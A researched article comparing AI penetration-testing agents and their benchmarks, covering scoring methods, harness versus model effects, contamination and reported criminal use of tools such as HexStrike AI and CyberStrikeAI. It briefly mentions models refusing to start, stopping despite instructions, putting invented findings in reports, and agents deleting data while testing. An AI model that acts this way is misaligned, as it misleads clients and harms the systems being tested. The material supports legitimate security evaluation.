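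Each model in the ranking had three runs. Each run's score was the sum of the severity ratings of the distinct flaws it found. The ratings follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A run that found all 14 flaws would score 105.2 points. theartificialq admits that CVSS ratings are not meant to be added up and uses the sum only as a rough measure.

GLM 5.1, an open-weight model released a week earlier, won clearly with an average of 61.1 over three runs, which ranged from 53.9 to 70.5. The average flaw was worth about 7.5 points, so 61.1 corresponds to roughly eight of the 14 flaws. GPT-5.4 came second. It tended to stop after finding a few flaws, despite instructions to continue. DeepSeek v3.2 did no better than Gemma 4 31B, a model about a twentieth of its size, and one free model from NVIDIA scored zero.

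Some models failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking. MiniMax M2.7 could not follow Strix's instructions for calling tools, so theartificialq left it out of the results. A multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 refused to start, responding that it had no network access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit a rate limit 105 times in one two-hour run, and the tester had to resume it by hand each time. A second run through another provider worked normally and scored 40.8, but it cost $55.90, about three times as much as a test with GPT-5.4. Sonnet is unranked because it had only one usable run.

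Most of the cheap models had similar, mediocre scores, and all the models that did clearly better cost noticeably more. theartificialq concludes that serious work with Strix requires a large, expensive model. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because its only target is a server whose details remain private, though this also means that no model could have memorised a walkthrough of it. The weak result for DeepSeek v3.2 helps to explain why Strix had only one finding in Escape's test, which used the same model.

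### A reviewer's impression of Shannon

Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting tools are getting uncomfortably good* is a hands-on review of Shannon Lite, CAI and BugTrace-AI, the last of which points out likely flaws without attacking them. On deliberately vulnerable applications, Shannon bypassed a login, extracted data and supplied screenshots and logs as evidence. The reviewer was reasonably confident that any flaw Shannon reported was real. A full run on a medium-sized application cost $8 to $10 in model fees, while Keygraph estimates in its README that a run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $50.

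The reviewer mainly criticized Shannon for "tunnel vision", because it ignored business logic and unusual configuration problems. This agrees with Keygraph's own description of the free edition. The reviewer liked CAI best, and it was more flexible, but it took a lot of setup and sometimes got stuck repeating the same steps. None of the three was ready to replace a human tester.

The review gives no list of known flaws and no count of findings, so it cannot show how much Shannon missed. Shannon's two false findings in Escape's test also give some reason to doubt the reviewer's confidence in its results. Keygraph is more cautious than the reviewer, warning in its README that the model may still put invented or weakly supported material into the final report and that a person has to check every finding.

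### From a flag to a report

A tool completes a benchmark task by submitting one correct flag, but a client receives a list of findings, and someone has to check each one before fixing it. Some findings may be false or duplicates, trivial problems may appear next to severe ones, and nobody can be sure which flaws the list leaves out.

In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose a way to score such lists. Most of the team works at Ethiack, a Portuguese company that has its own testing agent. Their protocol starts with the ground truth, a list of flaws that experts know are in the target. A language model compares each of the tool's findings with every entry on the list and marks all plausible matches. An algorithm then makes as many pairs as possible from these matches, using each finding and each entry at most once.

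Suppose the library's website has three known flaws, A, B and C, and a tool reports four findings. The first is vague and could describe A or B. The second and third both describe A, and the fourth matches nothing. If an evaluator paired the first finding with A, the next two would have nothing left to match, and the tool would get credit for only one flaw. The algorithm instead pairs the first finding with B and the second with A. The tool has two true positives, one duplicate and one false positive, and it has missed C. Three measures summarise the result:

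precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + missed flaws)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, all three are 2/3. Precision measures how much of a report is worth reading, and recall measures how much of the problem it covers. The F0.5 variant gives more weight to precision, for buyers who especially want to avoid false alarms. Duplicates are counted separately because they are correct but waste the reader's time.

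The protocol also awards points for severity. A flaw with a CVSS rating of 9 or more earns 50 points, one from 7 to 8.9 earns 30, one from 4 to 6.9 earns 15, and one rated lower earns 3. Under theartificialq's simple sum, two flaws rated 5 would count for slightly more than one rated 9.8. Under this protocol, the two flaws earn 30 points and the single critical one earns 50, which is closer to how a client would see it. Conde and colleagues say evaluators can choose other values.

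The hardest problem is that the list of known flaws may be incomplete. If a tool found a real flaw that wasn't on the list, it would be counted as a false positive. Conde and colleagues therefore have experts periodically review the findings that don't match the list, add any real flaws to it and rescore all the tools. This means precision and recall can change long after a test has finished, unlike a count of captured flags.

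One of their three targets, XBEN-090, is a task from the XBOW benchmark with a single flag. The experts listed 20 vulnerabilities in it, some of which its designers had not intended. A tool could get full marks on the task by capturing the flag, even if its report left out most of these vulnerabilities.

### Strix and PentAGI under the protocol

Conde and colleagues tested Strix, PentAGI and Claude Code on XBEN-090 and two larger practice applications, with 108 known flaws in all. Strix and PentAGI each ran with four models, and Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every setup had three fresh attempts at each target and received only the target's address and an instruction to find and exploit everything. The test did not include Shannon, which needs the source code to run.

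Claude Code with Sonnet had a precision of 81.24 percent. The precision figures for the next three setups are calculated from the differences that Conde and colleagues report. The last two columns show how many percentage points each setup was ahead of Strix with Sonnet.

| Setup | Precision | Lead in recall | Lead in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 17.3 | 12.4 |
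| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | – | – |

Excluding duplicates, about 5% of Strix's findings with Sonnet were false positives, compared with 19% for Claude Code and 30% for PentAGI. But Strix also found fewer real flaws per run. PentAGI had the highest severity score and the most false positives. Claude Code had the highest F1 and was the fastest and cheapest setup, though it produced many duplicates. No setup found every known flaw in a single run.

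The 95 percent is somewhat encouraging for Strix, but it falls short of the developers' promise of no false positives. Rates of false findings were especially high on XBEN-090, even for setups that reported few findings.

Conde and colleagues then merged the findings from each setup's three runs, as a client might do after repeated tests. Repeated runs help only if most of the findings they add are real. Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise, which gave it the highest F0.5 of all. PentAGI with Sonnet also found more real flaws, but it added so many false ones that its F0.5 fell below its average for a single run.

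Strix came last in Escape's test, where it found one of 20 flaws, but a month later it came first on one reasonable measure. The two tests used different targets and different models, and theartificialq's results suggest that DeepSeek v3.2 had held Strix back. A ranking of these tools is of little use without the model, the number of runs and the weight given to missed flaws relative to false alarms.

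With only three runs per setup, the results are also quite uncertain. Conde and colleagues rightly warn that a difference may be real even if it isn't statistically significant. The paper counts a standardised difference above 0.8 as large, and Claude Code and PentAGI with Sonnet differ by more than that on three of the four measures, reaching 1.55 for precision. Yet it describes them as "genuinely the most similar" pair, saying that none of the differences was significant and all were moderate or smaller.

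The scoring adds some uncertainty. The team tested its automatic matching on 50 findings that experts had already judged, and the model it chose for this misclassified only about one. But the researchers had selected those 50, so harder cases may be under-represented. PentAGI writes a single continuous report, which other models had to split into separate findings before scoring, so mistakes in the splitting would affect only PentAGI's results.

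Ethiack also has a commercial interest in the protocol, which it uses in *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* to compare the same three tools with its own agent, Hackian. The paper leaves Hackian out, and the team released its scoring code and list of flaws, so others can check the results or apply the method to new targets. They would also need to run newer models, since Ethiack wrote in *Strategy is Key* that the experiments were already a few months old.

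The protocol does not yet measure whether a tool damages what it tests, so a tool that deleted a client's customer records would score the same as one that submitted an identical report and did no damage. Keygraph tells users never to run Shannon on a live system, because its agents may create accounts or change or delete data while proving that a flaw is real.

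## HexStrike AI and Raptor: tools that leave the reasoning to a general assistant

In Escape's test, Claude Code found more flaws than PentAGI, Strix or Shannon, although it had no security harness. HexStrike AI and Raptor leave the reasoning to a general assistant of this kind. HexStrike AI lets the assistant run existing security programs. Raptor mostly supplies Claude Code with text files of instructions on how to do security research.

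### How HexStrike AI works

Muhammad Osama, a security researcher, put HexStrike AI on GitHub in July 2025. According to the README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the tool works with Claude Desktop, Cursor, Copilot in VS Code and any other assistant that supports MCP. A server on the user's computer runs the security programs, and a connector presents them to the assistant as functions with fields to fill in, such as the address to scan.

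A tester could ask the assistant in ordinary language what is running on the imaginary library's server. The assistant would look through the available functions, choose a network scanner and fill in the address. HexStrike AI would run the scanner, retry if the scan failed and return the output. The assistant would read the output and decide what to call next.

In the README, Osama also advertises an "Intelligent Decision Engine" that selects programs and settings, and more than 12 autonomous agents. Some of the agents' names, such as PerformanceMonitor and RateLimitDetector, sound more like ordinary support software than anything that reasons. Cankurt describes MCP-based tools as having no planning logic of their own, so they cannot make up for a weak model.

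The security company Check Point examined HexStrike AI's source code and credits the tool with turning vague requests into precise technical steps. But Check Point's main example is a function that receives a command the model has already written, so in that example, at least, the model has done most of the translating before HexStrike AI does anything.

The advertised number of programs is also a little too high. The README's lists have about 150 entries, but some programs appear under two headings, so there are roughly 135 different programs and services. PolicyLayer's *Hexstrike Ai MCP server* counts 150 functions that an assistant can call, including housekeeping jobs such as clearing a cache.

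### The figures in HexStrike AI's README

Osama gives precise figures for how well HexStrike AI performs:

| Measure | HexStrike AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities detected | 98.7% | 85% for manual testing |
| False positives | 2.1% | 15% for traditional scanners |
| Capture-the-flag tasks solved | 89% | 65% for human experts |
| Time to find a site's subdomains | 5–10 minutes | 2–4 hours by hand |
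| Time to test a web application | 20–45 minutes | 6–12 hours by hand |
| Time to write a report | 2–5 minutes | 4–12 hours by hand |

The README contains no method or data for any of them. It does not specify the targets, the model, the human testers or the number of runs. A detection rate of 98.7 percent would require a list of at least 75 known flaws, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to that figure. A test of that size would be a substantial research project, like the one by Conde and colleagues.

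The claimed speedups range from 16 to 144 times. They follow from the time ranges in the README, but Osama gives no source for those ranges. The comparison for finding subdomains (the separate addresses under one site's name, such as a catalogue and a staff portal) is especially doubtful. Human testers already use programs for this, including some that HexStrike AI calls, and those programs run no faster when an assistant starts them. The largest claimed speedup, 144 times, is for writing reports, and it covers only the time taken, not whether a client could rely on the report.

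Osama also mentions more than 15 high-impact vulnerabilities "discovered in testing" but does not identify any of them. None of these figures is a usable measure of hacking ability.

### Why HexStrike AI has no score of its own

No test could measure a single detection rate for HexStrike AI, because the result would depend on which assistant is used, as it does for PentestGPT's current release. A user who switches from a strong model to a weak one keeps the same 150 functions but may get far worse results.

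Users install the security programs separately, so two copies of HexStrike AI may have different programs available even when the model is the same. Some assistants also limit how many MCP functions they accept, a problem that Osama promised to fix in version 7. For a score to be useful, testers would therefore have to name the assistant, the model, the installed programs and the version of HexStrike AI.

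Frequent refusals would also give a model a low score, however much it knew about hacking. Osama advises users to explain their role and their connection to the target first, because models may otherwise decline to help. The assistant usually has only the user's word that these claims are true.

Cankurt considers MCP the fastest-growing design in the field, partly because such tools are cheap to build. There is some evidence that leaving all the planning to the assistant worsens performance. Cankurt cites CHECKMATE, a research system in which the language model describes the situation in a formal language and a conventional planning algorithm works out the order of the steps. It beat Claude Code's own agent by more than 20 percent on success rate and was more than 50 percent faster and cheaper. A newer model might plan well enough to close the gap, but the result suggests that a harness may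 still need a planner.

### Raptor's instructions for Claude Code

Raptor has even less machinery for running an agent. *RAPTOR* describes it as a research framework based on Claude Code. Its five authors, Gadi Evron, Daniel Cuthbert, Thomas Dullien, Michael Bargury and John Cartwright, are all established figures in security. Dullien is better known as Halvar Flake, and one of the nine "expert personas" that Raptor's users can call up is partly named after him.

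According to a January 2026 copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, Claude Code always reads a basic instruction file. It adds advice on analysis, thinking like an attacker and recovering from errors when relevant, and loads a persona only when the user asks for one. The instructions start at about 360 tokens and grow to at most 2,500, or a few pages, which leaves most of the model's context free for the work.

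Raptor also includes Python code that runs established security programs. If the tester had the source code of the library's catalogue, Raptor could run two programs that search code for risky patterns. Claude Code would then judge which results were real flaws, write a proof of concept and suggest a repair. For compiled software, Raptor uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until it crashes.

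Most of this is closer to vulnerability research than to penetration testing, although Raptor's full name includes the words "Penetration Testing". In the January version, the command for testing live web applications was a placeholder that Raptor's authors told users to treat as alpha software. Comparing Raptor with Strix or PentAGI on a website would therefore have tested one of Raptor's least finished parts.

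### What Raptor's authors report

The January README lists what Raptor can do but no vulnerabilities that Raptor has discovered. The nearest thing to a real case is a feature for repairing flaws that Google had found and disclosed in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The README does not report whether FFmpeg's developers adopted any of the repairs.

The only measurement is a small table of how well different models write exploits in Raptor, which the authors label as very much experimental. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 all produced C code that compiled, at about $0.03 per vulnerability. Models running on the user's own computer often produced broken code. The table doesn't give the number of attempts, and code that compiles may still fail to exploit anything. But the quality of Raptor's exploits changed with the model, which supports the general point that tools of this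 design depend on the model they use.

Evron and colleagues describe their tool much more modestly than Osama describes his. They call Raptor "a quick hack" that they built in their free time, and its technical guide, *RAPTOR*, has a section headed "What's Not Working". They also warn that Raptor installs software without prompting the user unless it is run in a prepared container.

Raptor's offensive agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before any dangerous operation. If that rule exists only in the instructions, it works only when Claude Code recognises the danger and follows the rule, whereas a check in the harness's code would not rely on the model to do either.

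### Forum posts about HexStrike AI

Reports of criminal use are a different kind of evidence because they don't come from the tools' makers. Most of those about HexStrike AI go back to Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025), published on 3 September. Eight days earlier, Citrix had disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that companies use to manage network traffic and remote access. Within 12 hours of the disclosure, Check Point saw people on underground forums discussing how to use HexStrike AI to find and attack vulnerable machines. One post in Russian claimed success. Others offered to sell lists of machines they had found by scanning, which Check Point describes as "seemingly vulnerable".

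These posts show interest in the tool but do not confirm an intrusion. Check Point names no victim and documents no attack that used HexStrike AI, and people selling access have a reason to exaggerate. Attackers were exploiting the most serious of the three flaws anyway, so break-ins through it do not show that HexStrike AI works. Check Point still concludes that attackers are already using the tool on the Citrix flaws.

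Check Point's report says the forum talk took place within hours of HexStrike AI's release, but version 6.0 was public by 14 August, almost two weeks before Citrix disclosed the flaws. The forum users claimed that the tool cuts exploitation "from days to under 10 minutes", while Check Point itself says only that a task can be "initiated" in that time.

Some later accounts kept more of this uncertainty than others. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* attributes the posts to "alleged threat actors". In the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025) attributes unauthorised access directly to the tool. However, the headline of a news article it lists reports only that criminals "boast" of using it.

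Osama presents HexStrike AI as a tool for legitimate testers. The README permits authorised tests, bug bounties and competitions, and forbids unauthorised testing and data theft. In a description reposted on the OpenText Cybersecurity Community (2025), he stresses that a human works with the assistant throughout. But that person may be an attacker, and Osama has no practical way to enforce the rules on people who run the code on their own computers.

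### Downloads of Villager

Villager, another MCP-based tool, appeared in late July 2025 on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a former player for a Chinese capture-the-flag team uploaded it. Its presumed maker, the Chinese group Cyberspike, presents it as a product for authorised testing. The tool combines the security programs of Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

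*Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) reports about 10,000 downloads of Villager in two months. Regalado and Rousseau, who work for the AI security company Straiker, warn that criminals could widely adopt Villager, as they did the commercial testing tool Cobalt Strike. They base this forecast on the tool's features and availability and do not report an attack.

A download count doesn't show who downloaded the package or whether they ran it, and it can include automated copies and repeat installations. TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting tool has appeared online* says the users "most likely" include attackers, which is plausible. ITPro stated this as fact in a headline that hackers had downloaded Villager 10,000 times.

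### CyberStrikeAI on an attacker's server

The evidence of real use is stronger for CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform with more than 100 security tools. In a campaign that became public in February 2026, an attacker broke into hundreds of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru linked CyberStrikeAI to an internet address the attacker had used to scan for vulnerable firewalls. According to SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks*, 21 addresses ran the platform between 20 January and 26 February, and one of them had communicated with breached firewalls.

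The Hacker News concludes that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI in the attacks. The security company NopalCyber is more cautious and describes an overlap between the campaign's servers and wider use of the platform. Its caution is reasonable, because Team Cymru identified the software from a banner, which is text a server uses to identify itself. The banner shows that CyberStrikeAI was on a server in a real campaign, but not which steps the software carried out.

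NopalCyber also reports that the attacker got in through management pages open to the internet and weak passwords without two-factor authentication, not through flaws in FortiGate's software. It credits AI with letting the attacker work at a speed and scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team. The campaign therefore suggests that AI saved labour on easy targets, but not that it could break into well-defended ones.

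The attacker later took over Active Directory systems inside some of the networks, the kind of work that GOAD imitates. A person could have done that part, with or without a model's help, but it would be an impressive result if an agent did it.

An attacker's choice of CyberStrikeAI is more independent evidence of its usefulness than a developer's README, because the attacker has no paper to publish or subscription to sell. But finding the platform on a server does not show how many firewalls the attacker failed to breach, how much the model contributed or whether a conventional scanner would have worked as well against weak passwords.

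## Separating the tool from the model

Developers often change both the tool and the model between published results. In *AWE* (2026), for example, Jaswal and Baghel report that their tool solved 51.9 percent of the XBOW tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, while a rival, MAPTA, solved 76.9 percent with GPT-5. The 25-point difference could come from the tools, the models or both. To separate them, a tester has to keep one fixed and change the other, as theartificialq did by running Strix with 18 models.

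### Five older tools with newer models

In February 2026, Deng and colleagues reran five published tools on XBOW with several models. The tools were the original PentestGPT, Cochise, AutoPT (a single agent that moves through fixed stages), and PentestAgent and VulnBot, which both divide the work among several agents. The table shows the percentage of tasks each tool solved.

| Tool | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, thinking mode |
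|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 53 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 50 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 61 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 56 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | Not tested |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised scores by 11 points on average, nearly as much as the 12-point gap between the best and worst tools using GPT-4o. PentestGPT's score almost doubled, from 27 to 42 to 53 percent, with no change to its design. Someone who saw 27 percent in one paper and 53 percent in another could easily conclude that the tool had improved.

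In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers. With this mode off, GPT-5.2 scored only 43 to 52 percent in the same four tools, slightly above GPT-5. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify what a test measured.

The GPT-4o and GPT-5 figures are the best of three runs, while Deng and colleagues label the GPT-5.2 figures as means. That label is probably wrong, because in the text they describe PentestAgent's 61 percent and PentestGPT version 2's 85 percent as best-of-three results, with means of 59 and 83 respectively. The columns are comparable if the label is wrong, but if the GPT-5.2 figures are means, the newer model helped slightly more than the table suggests.

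Newer models made less difference on the GOAD network. PentestGPT took over none of the five hosts with GPT-4o and one with either GPT-5 or GPT-5.2.

### Why the tools became more alike

Deng and colleagues argue that the differences between tools shrank because much of each design made up for a weakness that newer models no longer have. For example, a model that can read a whole scan has little need for PentestGPT's parsing module, whose summary might leave out the one line that matters. A better model also gains less from narrow agent roles, which help models that lose track of long instructions, and from a library of manuals, which helps models that don't know the security programs.

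The tools' scores did converge, but less than the researchers suggest. They report the gap between the best and worst tools as a percentage of the worst score, and by that measure it fell from 44 percent with GPT-4o to 22.5 percent with GPT-5. In points, the gap fell from 12 to 9, and it was 11 among the four tools tested with GPT-5.2. On the 13 practice machines from the original PentestGPT study, they report that the gap shrank from two machines to one. That comparison leaves out Cochise, which gained full control of four machines with every model, while the other tools gained full control of seven or eight with GPT-5. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four.

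Cochise is an exception because its harness seems to have limited the models. Its instructions and methods are designed for Active Directory, where it did better than the other older tools, but a stronger model did not improve its results on ordinary machines.

Capability gaps and complexity barriers, which Deng's team call Type A and Type B failures, help to explain the pattern. The table breaks the failures down by cause.

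| Cause of failure | Type | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing program or wrong command syntax | A | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | A | 16% |
| Forgotten findings | B | 18% |
| Committing to one path too early | B | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | B | 12% |
| Failure to connect the stages of an attack | B | 12% |

A model that has learned more about security programs makes fewer Type A mistakes, whichever tool it runs in. These mistakes caused most failures on the short XBOW tasks, so scores there rose and moved closer together. Most failures on GOAD were Type B, and scores there barely rose.

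Deng and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove Type B failures, which is why PentestGPT version 2 has its planner. The GOAD results support this conclusion, but a scale of zero to five hosts would hide moderate progress. Deng and colleagues also tested the newer models only inside older harnesses, which might prevent a model from planning as well as it could.

### A plain coding agent as a control

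*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, July 2026) tested what a security harness adds by removing it. The paper used plain coding agents, which are general programming assistants without any security-specific harness. The researchers, from Kroda Labs, reasoned that many web attacks are programming tasks. An agent writes a script that sends a request, reads the reply and adjusts the script, much as a programmer fixes a bug.

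For each of the 104 XBOW tasks, their software started the vulnerable application, hid a new random flag in it and gave the agent the application's address. The agent worked in an isolated environment with Kali Linux's security programs but had no special planner, long-term memory or attack library. A task counted as solved if the correct flag appeared anywhere in the agent's output. Each setup attempted the whole benchmark twice, with a spending limit for each task.

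| Agent and model | First pass | Second pass | Solved in both | Solved in either | Limit per task | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 44 | 67 | $0.75 | $11.93 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 39 | 65 | $0.75 | $12.00 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 81 | $0.75 | $27.71 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 74 | 92 | $1.50 | $50.49 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 99 | $5.00 | $69.53 |

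Codex averaged 67.3 percent on the XBOW benchmark with GPT-5, 79.8 percent with GPT-5.2 and 92.3 percent with GPT-5.5. PentestGPT version 2 reached 91 percent in its best run with Claude Opus 4.5. The models differ, so these scores don't show that Codex is the better tool, but a very high XBOW score no longer requires a harness built for security work.

The gains varied by type of flaw. Codex's success rate rose from 50 percent with GPT-5 to 92 percent with GPT-5.5 on tasks involving unsafe page templates, but only from 79 to 86 percent on the seven tasks involving business logic.

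A plain agent still has a harness, but not one designed for security. With the same model, Codex solved 12 or 13 more tasks than the other two assistants on the first pass. It also cost more than twice as much, partly because the others stopped sooner on tasks they failed. The choice of plain agent therefore affects how useful a security tool appears. Dhakal and colleagues used Codex for the rest of their study because it was the strongest, which makes the control harder to beat.

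Codex with GPT-5 solved an average of 70 tasks without added security advice, 61 with a detailed prompt for each task, and 64 with a prompt that replaced the general instructions. Each prompt also added about $5 to the cost of a pass. Two prompts are too few to show that advice never helps, but a tool made mostly of written instructions should be compared with the same assistant without them.

The control also gives some reason to doubt that only a special planner can overcome Type B failures. With GPT-5, the older tools failed 51 to 60 percent of the XBOW tasks. About a third of the XBOW failures that Deng's team classified were Type B, which would amount to 16 to 19 percent of all tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 failed only 8 percent in total, so a newer model and a better general harness together must have overcome many of the Type B failures, at least on short tasks.

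### What the security harness adds

Dhakal and colleagues define a tool's "architecture residual" as its published score minus the plain agent's average score in a single pass, with the closest matching model:

residual = published score − plain-agent score

For MAPTA with GPT-5, the residual is 76.9 − 67.3 = 9.6 points. For PentestGPT version 2 with GPT-5.2, it is 85 − 79.8 = 5.2 points. On their own scale, a residual of up to 5 points means that two systems are practically comparable, and one of 5 to 15 points means that the harness may help.

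The figure for version 2 is too high because it compares the tool's best run with Codex's average. With version 2's mean of 83 percent, the residual is about 3.2 points, within the "practically comparable" range. The reasoning setting matters even more, since version 2 scored 76 percent with thinking mode off, below plain Codex.

In Deng's tests with GPT-5.2, version 2 beat the weaker baseline, a bare command line, by 31 points. Codex, a coding assistant with no features built for security testing, achieved most of that gain. Version 2's typed tools, planner and memory may all work as intended, but on short web tasks they mostly duplicate what a good coding assistant already does.

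MAPTA's larger residual also needs explanation. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes a team in which a coordinator plans the test, other agents carry out parts of it, and a validator checks each suspected flaw by exploiting it. On XBOW, only the coordinator ran, issuing commands and writing Python programs by itself. David and Gervais used the full team only to test ten open-source applications, where it had the source code and found 19 vulnerabilities.

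The 9.6 points therefore cannot be due to MAPTA's multi-agent design. Its coordinator may have had better instructions than Codex, but the test conditions also differed. David and Gervais gave MAPTA a description of each task as well as the address. According to *AWE*, MAPTA also used GPT-5's extended reasoning, while Dhakal and colleagues set GPT-5 to medium effort.

MAPTA attempted the whole benchmark for $21.38, about 23 percent less than one pass with Codex. Two Codex passes together solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA, but cost $55.42. A user who pays for every attempt might reasonably prefer MAPTA.

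### How older tools may have understated the models

Combined, the two studies show that the five older tools scored 18 to 27 points below plain Codex with GPT-5, and the four that Deng's team retested scored 19 to 30 points below it with GPT-5.2. In one respect, these differences understate Codex's lead, because the older tools' scores are best-of-three results and Codex's are single-pass averages.

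The older security harnesses seem to have made the models less effective than an ordinary coding assistant would have. PentestGPT solved 42 percent of the tasks with GPT-5, while Codex solved about two thirds with the same model, so PentestGPT's score alone would have understated what GPT-5 could do. MAPTA supports this reading, because another team's simple agent solved 77 percent with GPT-5.

The comparison is rough because the two teams used different budgets, infrastructure and copies of the benchmark. Broken tasks in Deng's copy could explain only a small part of the difference in scores. PentestGPT version 2 solved 91 percent of the tasks in that copy, so at most nine could have been impossible, assuming every tool attempted the same copy. A more serious concern is that GPT-5.2 solved only 54 percent with a bare command line, while Codex averaged 80 percent, even though neither had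 a security harness. Codex's general harness may account for the 26-point difference, or something in Deng's test conditions may have lowered all the older tools' scores.

An earlier case had better controls. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied InterCode-CTF, a collection of 100 hacking tasks for high-school students. Google DeepMind had reported a score of 29 percent with an early Gemini model, and EnIGMA, with its specialised interactive tools, had reached 72 percent. In December 2024, a fairly simple agent from Turtayev's team solved 95 percent.

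The 95 percent is less directly comparable than it looks. The team excluded 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed, and allowed five attempts at each of the other 85. Their tests of GPT-4o on those 85 tasks are more informative:

| Harness around GPT-4o | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark harness | 1 | 26 |
| Original benchmark harness | 10 | 43 |
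| Improved harness | 5 | 79 |

The improved harness installed programs that the model had tried to use, let it see its full history and prompted it to reason before each action. It also checked the format of the model's commands and allowed 30 turns per attempt instead of ten. These were ordinary changes, but GPT-4o solved almost twice as many tasks with half as many attempts. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had understated the models' abilities.

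A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might show it with a better harness. The harness's effect on scores also makes comparisons between models less reliable. In Deng's five older tools, GPT-5 scored only 2.4 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on average. The two models may be similar at web hacking, in which case tool design would explain most of MAPTA's lead over AWE. Or the older harnesses may have prevented the stronger model from showing its advantage.

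### Chance, repairs and spending limits

Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of its two passes, but only 59 of them were the same. It solved another 22 in only one pass and 23 in neither, so its result changed on more than a fifth of the tasks despite the identical totals.

These changes give a rough idea of how much a total depends on luck. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two attempts give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). The task adds half of that, p(1 − p), to the variance of the total for one pass, so half the number of changed results estimates that variance. For Codex with GPT-5, the estimate is 22/2 = 11, which gives a standard deviation of √11, or about 3.3 tasks.

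MAPTA solved ten more tasks than Codex's average. If MAPTA's results vary about as much as Codex's, the standard error of that difference is about four tasks, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. PentestGPT version 2's mean was only about three tasks higher than that of Codex with GPT-5.2, with a standard error of between two and three tasks, so chance could easily explain that lead.

Several of the benchmark's tasks no longer work as published because the software they depend on has changed. David and Gervais supplied fixes for 43 of the 104 tasks, and Dhakal's team reports in *Baselines Before Architecture* that it repaired about 40. Both teams published their repairs, but the repaired tasks may differ between them. A developer who skipped the repairs could score lower with an equally good tool.

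The spending limit per task was also higher for newer models, rising from $0.75 for GPT-5 to $1.50 for GPT-5.2 and $5.00 for GPT-5.5. A higher limit mostly helps on hard tasks, since an agent stops spending once it solves a task. With GPT-5, Codex spent an average of $0.15 on each task it solved and $0.51 on each one it failed. It might have solved some of those it failed with a larger budget.

But the limit does not account for the whole improvement. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for at most $0.75 each, more than the 81 it solved with GPT-5 in two passes combined, even though GPT-5.5 costs more per token. Dhakal and colleagues caution that an agent given a strict limit from the start might have behaved differently.

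### Memorised tasks

The effect of memorised tasks, or contamination, is harder to measure. New random flags stop a model from reciting an old flag, but it may still remember that a particular bookshop application has a flaw in its search page. It could then go straight to that page, whereas a tester new to the application would have to explore the application first.

Turtayev and colleagues found signs that models had seen some InterCode-CTF tasks in training. When stuck, an agent using GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. When the team told an agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them in one or two turns. The team attributed those seven to the tasks being easy, but could not rule out that the training data included part of the benchmark.

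A newer model's higher score on XBOW could reflect better memory of the benchmark as well as greater skill, because it may have been trained on more material about the tasks. The tasks have been public since at least 2024, and published material about them keeps growing. Keygraph, for instance, released Shannon's logs for all 104 tasks.

With GPT-5.5, Codex took a median of 54 seconds per task, down from 165 with GPT-5, and used 44 percent fewer tokens. Either greater skill or recognition of the tasks could explain this, since both would reduce mistakes. *Baselines Before Architecture* recommends using private tasks or altered versions of public ones to distinguish between the two, but none of these studies did so on XBOW.

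### ARTEMIS on a live university network

A real network has no published solutions for a model to memorise. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with several agents on a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 hosts, mostly Unix-based, across 12 subnetworks. The researchers, from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the AI security company Gray Swan AI, also built ARTEMIS, one of the agents tested.

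Each professional received $2,000, an ordinary student account and a virtual machine running Kali Linux, and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same kind of machine. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network.

Every valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical vulnerability, plus points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. Testers lost some of the difficulty points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. The scoring therefore rewarded technical difficulty more than a client normally would.

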